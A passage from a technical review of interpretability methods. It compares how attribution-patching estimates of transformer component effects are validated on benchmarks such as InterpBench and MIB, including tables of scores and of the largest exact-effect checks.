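Researchers can also test estimates on a model whose circuit they already know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, provide 86 small transformers for this purpose. For most of them, they started from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, which makes it very different from a trained model. They therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs, with two extra requirements:

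- If a component corresponds to a step of the program, patching it must change the output in the same way as changing that step.
- If a component corresponds to no step, patching it must leave the output unchanged.

The second requirement makes these models useful for checking single-component estimates. Components outside the circuit have almost no exact patching effect, so a good estimate should clearly separate them from the components inside it. The known circuit doesn't specify how large the effects should be, so it can't be used to check the size of an estimate. The separation also depends on the replacement value, since it held with mean ablation, but with zero ablation some components outside the circuit affected the output.

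Gupta and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. ACDC, which uses no gradients, scored highest, though not significantly higher than EAP-IG. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) scored poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models met both requirements on every validation example. Such small gradients can make EAP greatly underestimate a connection's effect, as with saturated attention.

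Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test and argue that a method that fails on it will not work on the most advanced models. That conclusion does not follow if the small gradients are a side effect of the unusual training. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. The model for the name task has six layers with four heads each.

### Benchmarks for whole circuits

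Plain EAP did much better on ordinary language models in a larger benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The benchmark keeps the connections that a method selects, patches all the others, and calculates

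f = (metric with the circuit − metric with everything patched) / (metric of the full model − metric with everything patched)

If f is 1, the circuit reproduces the full model's metric. The benchmark calculates f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which favors methods that find helpful components. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which favors methods that match the full model, including its harmful components.

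The next table shows the second score (lower is better) on the three ordinary tests where Mueller and colleagues could also measure every connection exactly. The last column shows the AUROC (higher is better) on a small model with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
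| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Exact measurement gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did much worse than its approximations everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact measurement because it took so long, and the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

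Interactions alone can't explain the gap, because plain EAP also estimates separate effects. The smaller number of prompts is a more plausible explanation for Qwen, but it is less convincing for the known circuit, where extra noise should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. Chance may have contributed to that result, since even random scores averaged 0.44 over three seeds.

Exact single effects can score badly on this benchmark, so a bad score does not show that a method estimates them badly. A method that scores well may still estimate them poorly. GIM produced better circuits than EAP in Edin and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than attribution patching for single heads. Shah and colleagues' held-out test of COAR has the same limitation, because it measures how well the method predicts the effects of joint ablations.

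Other researchers have used MIB to compare newer methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP's coefficients and tested the modified methods on Llama 3.1. It concluded that RelP works well for connections between large components, though it reported only the best-performing variant of RelP.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that also covered circuit localisation. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several localisation methods into ensembles, and others tried to choose connections better or isolate the effects of paths. These are sensible ways to find better circuits, but an entry can improve its score by selecting connections differently without making any single estimate more accurate.

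### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a task's circuit recurs from prompt to prompt and whether it is specific to the task. The study used EAP-IG and RelP to score components on six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, it selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts.

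With heads and MLP layers as components, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. With single neurons, these figures fell to 3.9% and 4.5%.

Circuits made of larger components were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more under RelP. Different tasks shared many of the same MLP layers, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models. Neuron circuits were much more specific.

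Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that gave every prompt the same arbitrary ranking would be consistent. The bootstrap tests by Méloux and colleagues have a similar limitation. They measure how much results vary, so they cannot detect an error that is the same in every sample.

The two methods often disagreed, which is more worrying for single-component estimates. Their scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP layers, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The two methods therefore cannot both be good estimates of the same quantity. They may be estimating different quantities, since EAP-IG changes all the activations together and so includes interactions.

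The study did not compare the scores with exact effects, so it does not show which method is more accurate. That comparison would be easy for the larger components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so measuring the exact effect of each one on 1,000 prompts takes 234,000 patched runs. If the prompts are short, this is a few minutes of GPU time at the rate assumed earlier.

### The largest checks

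Qwen3-32B is the largest model in these comparisons with exact effects, but that check covered only three layers. Kramár and colleagues checked whole models at separate token positions, but with prompts of no more than about 40 tokens. Both checks are far smaller than a sweep of every neuron on a 1,024-token prompt in a model the size of Chinchilla.

| Study | Largest model | Components | Reference measurement |
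|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Pythia-12B | Neurons and attention components at each position | Exact single effects |
| Zhang and Wang | Gemma-2-9B | Attention heads | Exact single effects |
| Zhang and colleagues, single prompts | Qwen3-32B | 25,600 neurons in each of three layers | Exact single effects |
| Zhang and colleagues, averages over prompts | Qwen3-8B | 1,152 attention heads | Exact single effects on 100 prompts |
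| Wulff and Cangelosi | GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 | Attention outputs of whole layers | Exact single effects |
| Compressed sensing study | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 attention heads | Single ablations |
| Méloux and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Connections | Exact single effects |
| Shah and colleagues | Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of weights | New joint ablations |
| Gupta and colleagues | Small trained transformers | Connections | Known circuits |
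| Mueller and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Connections and components | Metric when only the circuit is kept |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Qwen3-4B | Heads, MLP layers and neurons | Joint ablation of circuits |
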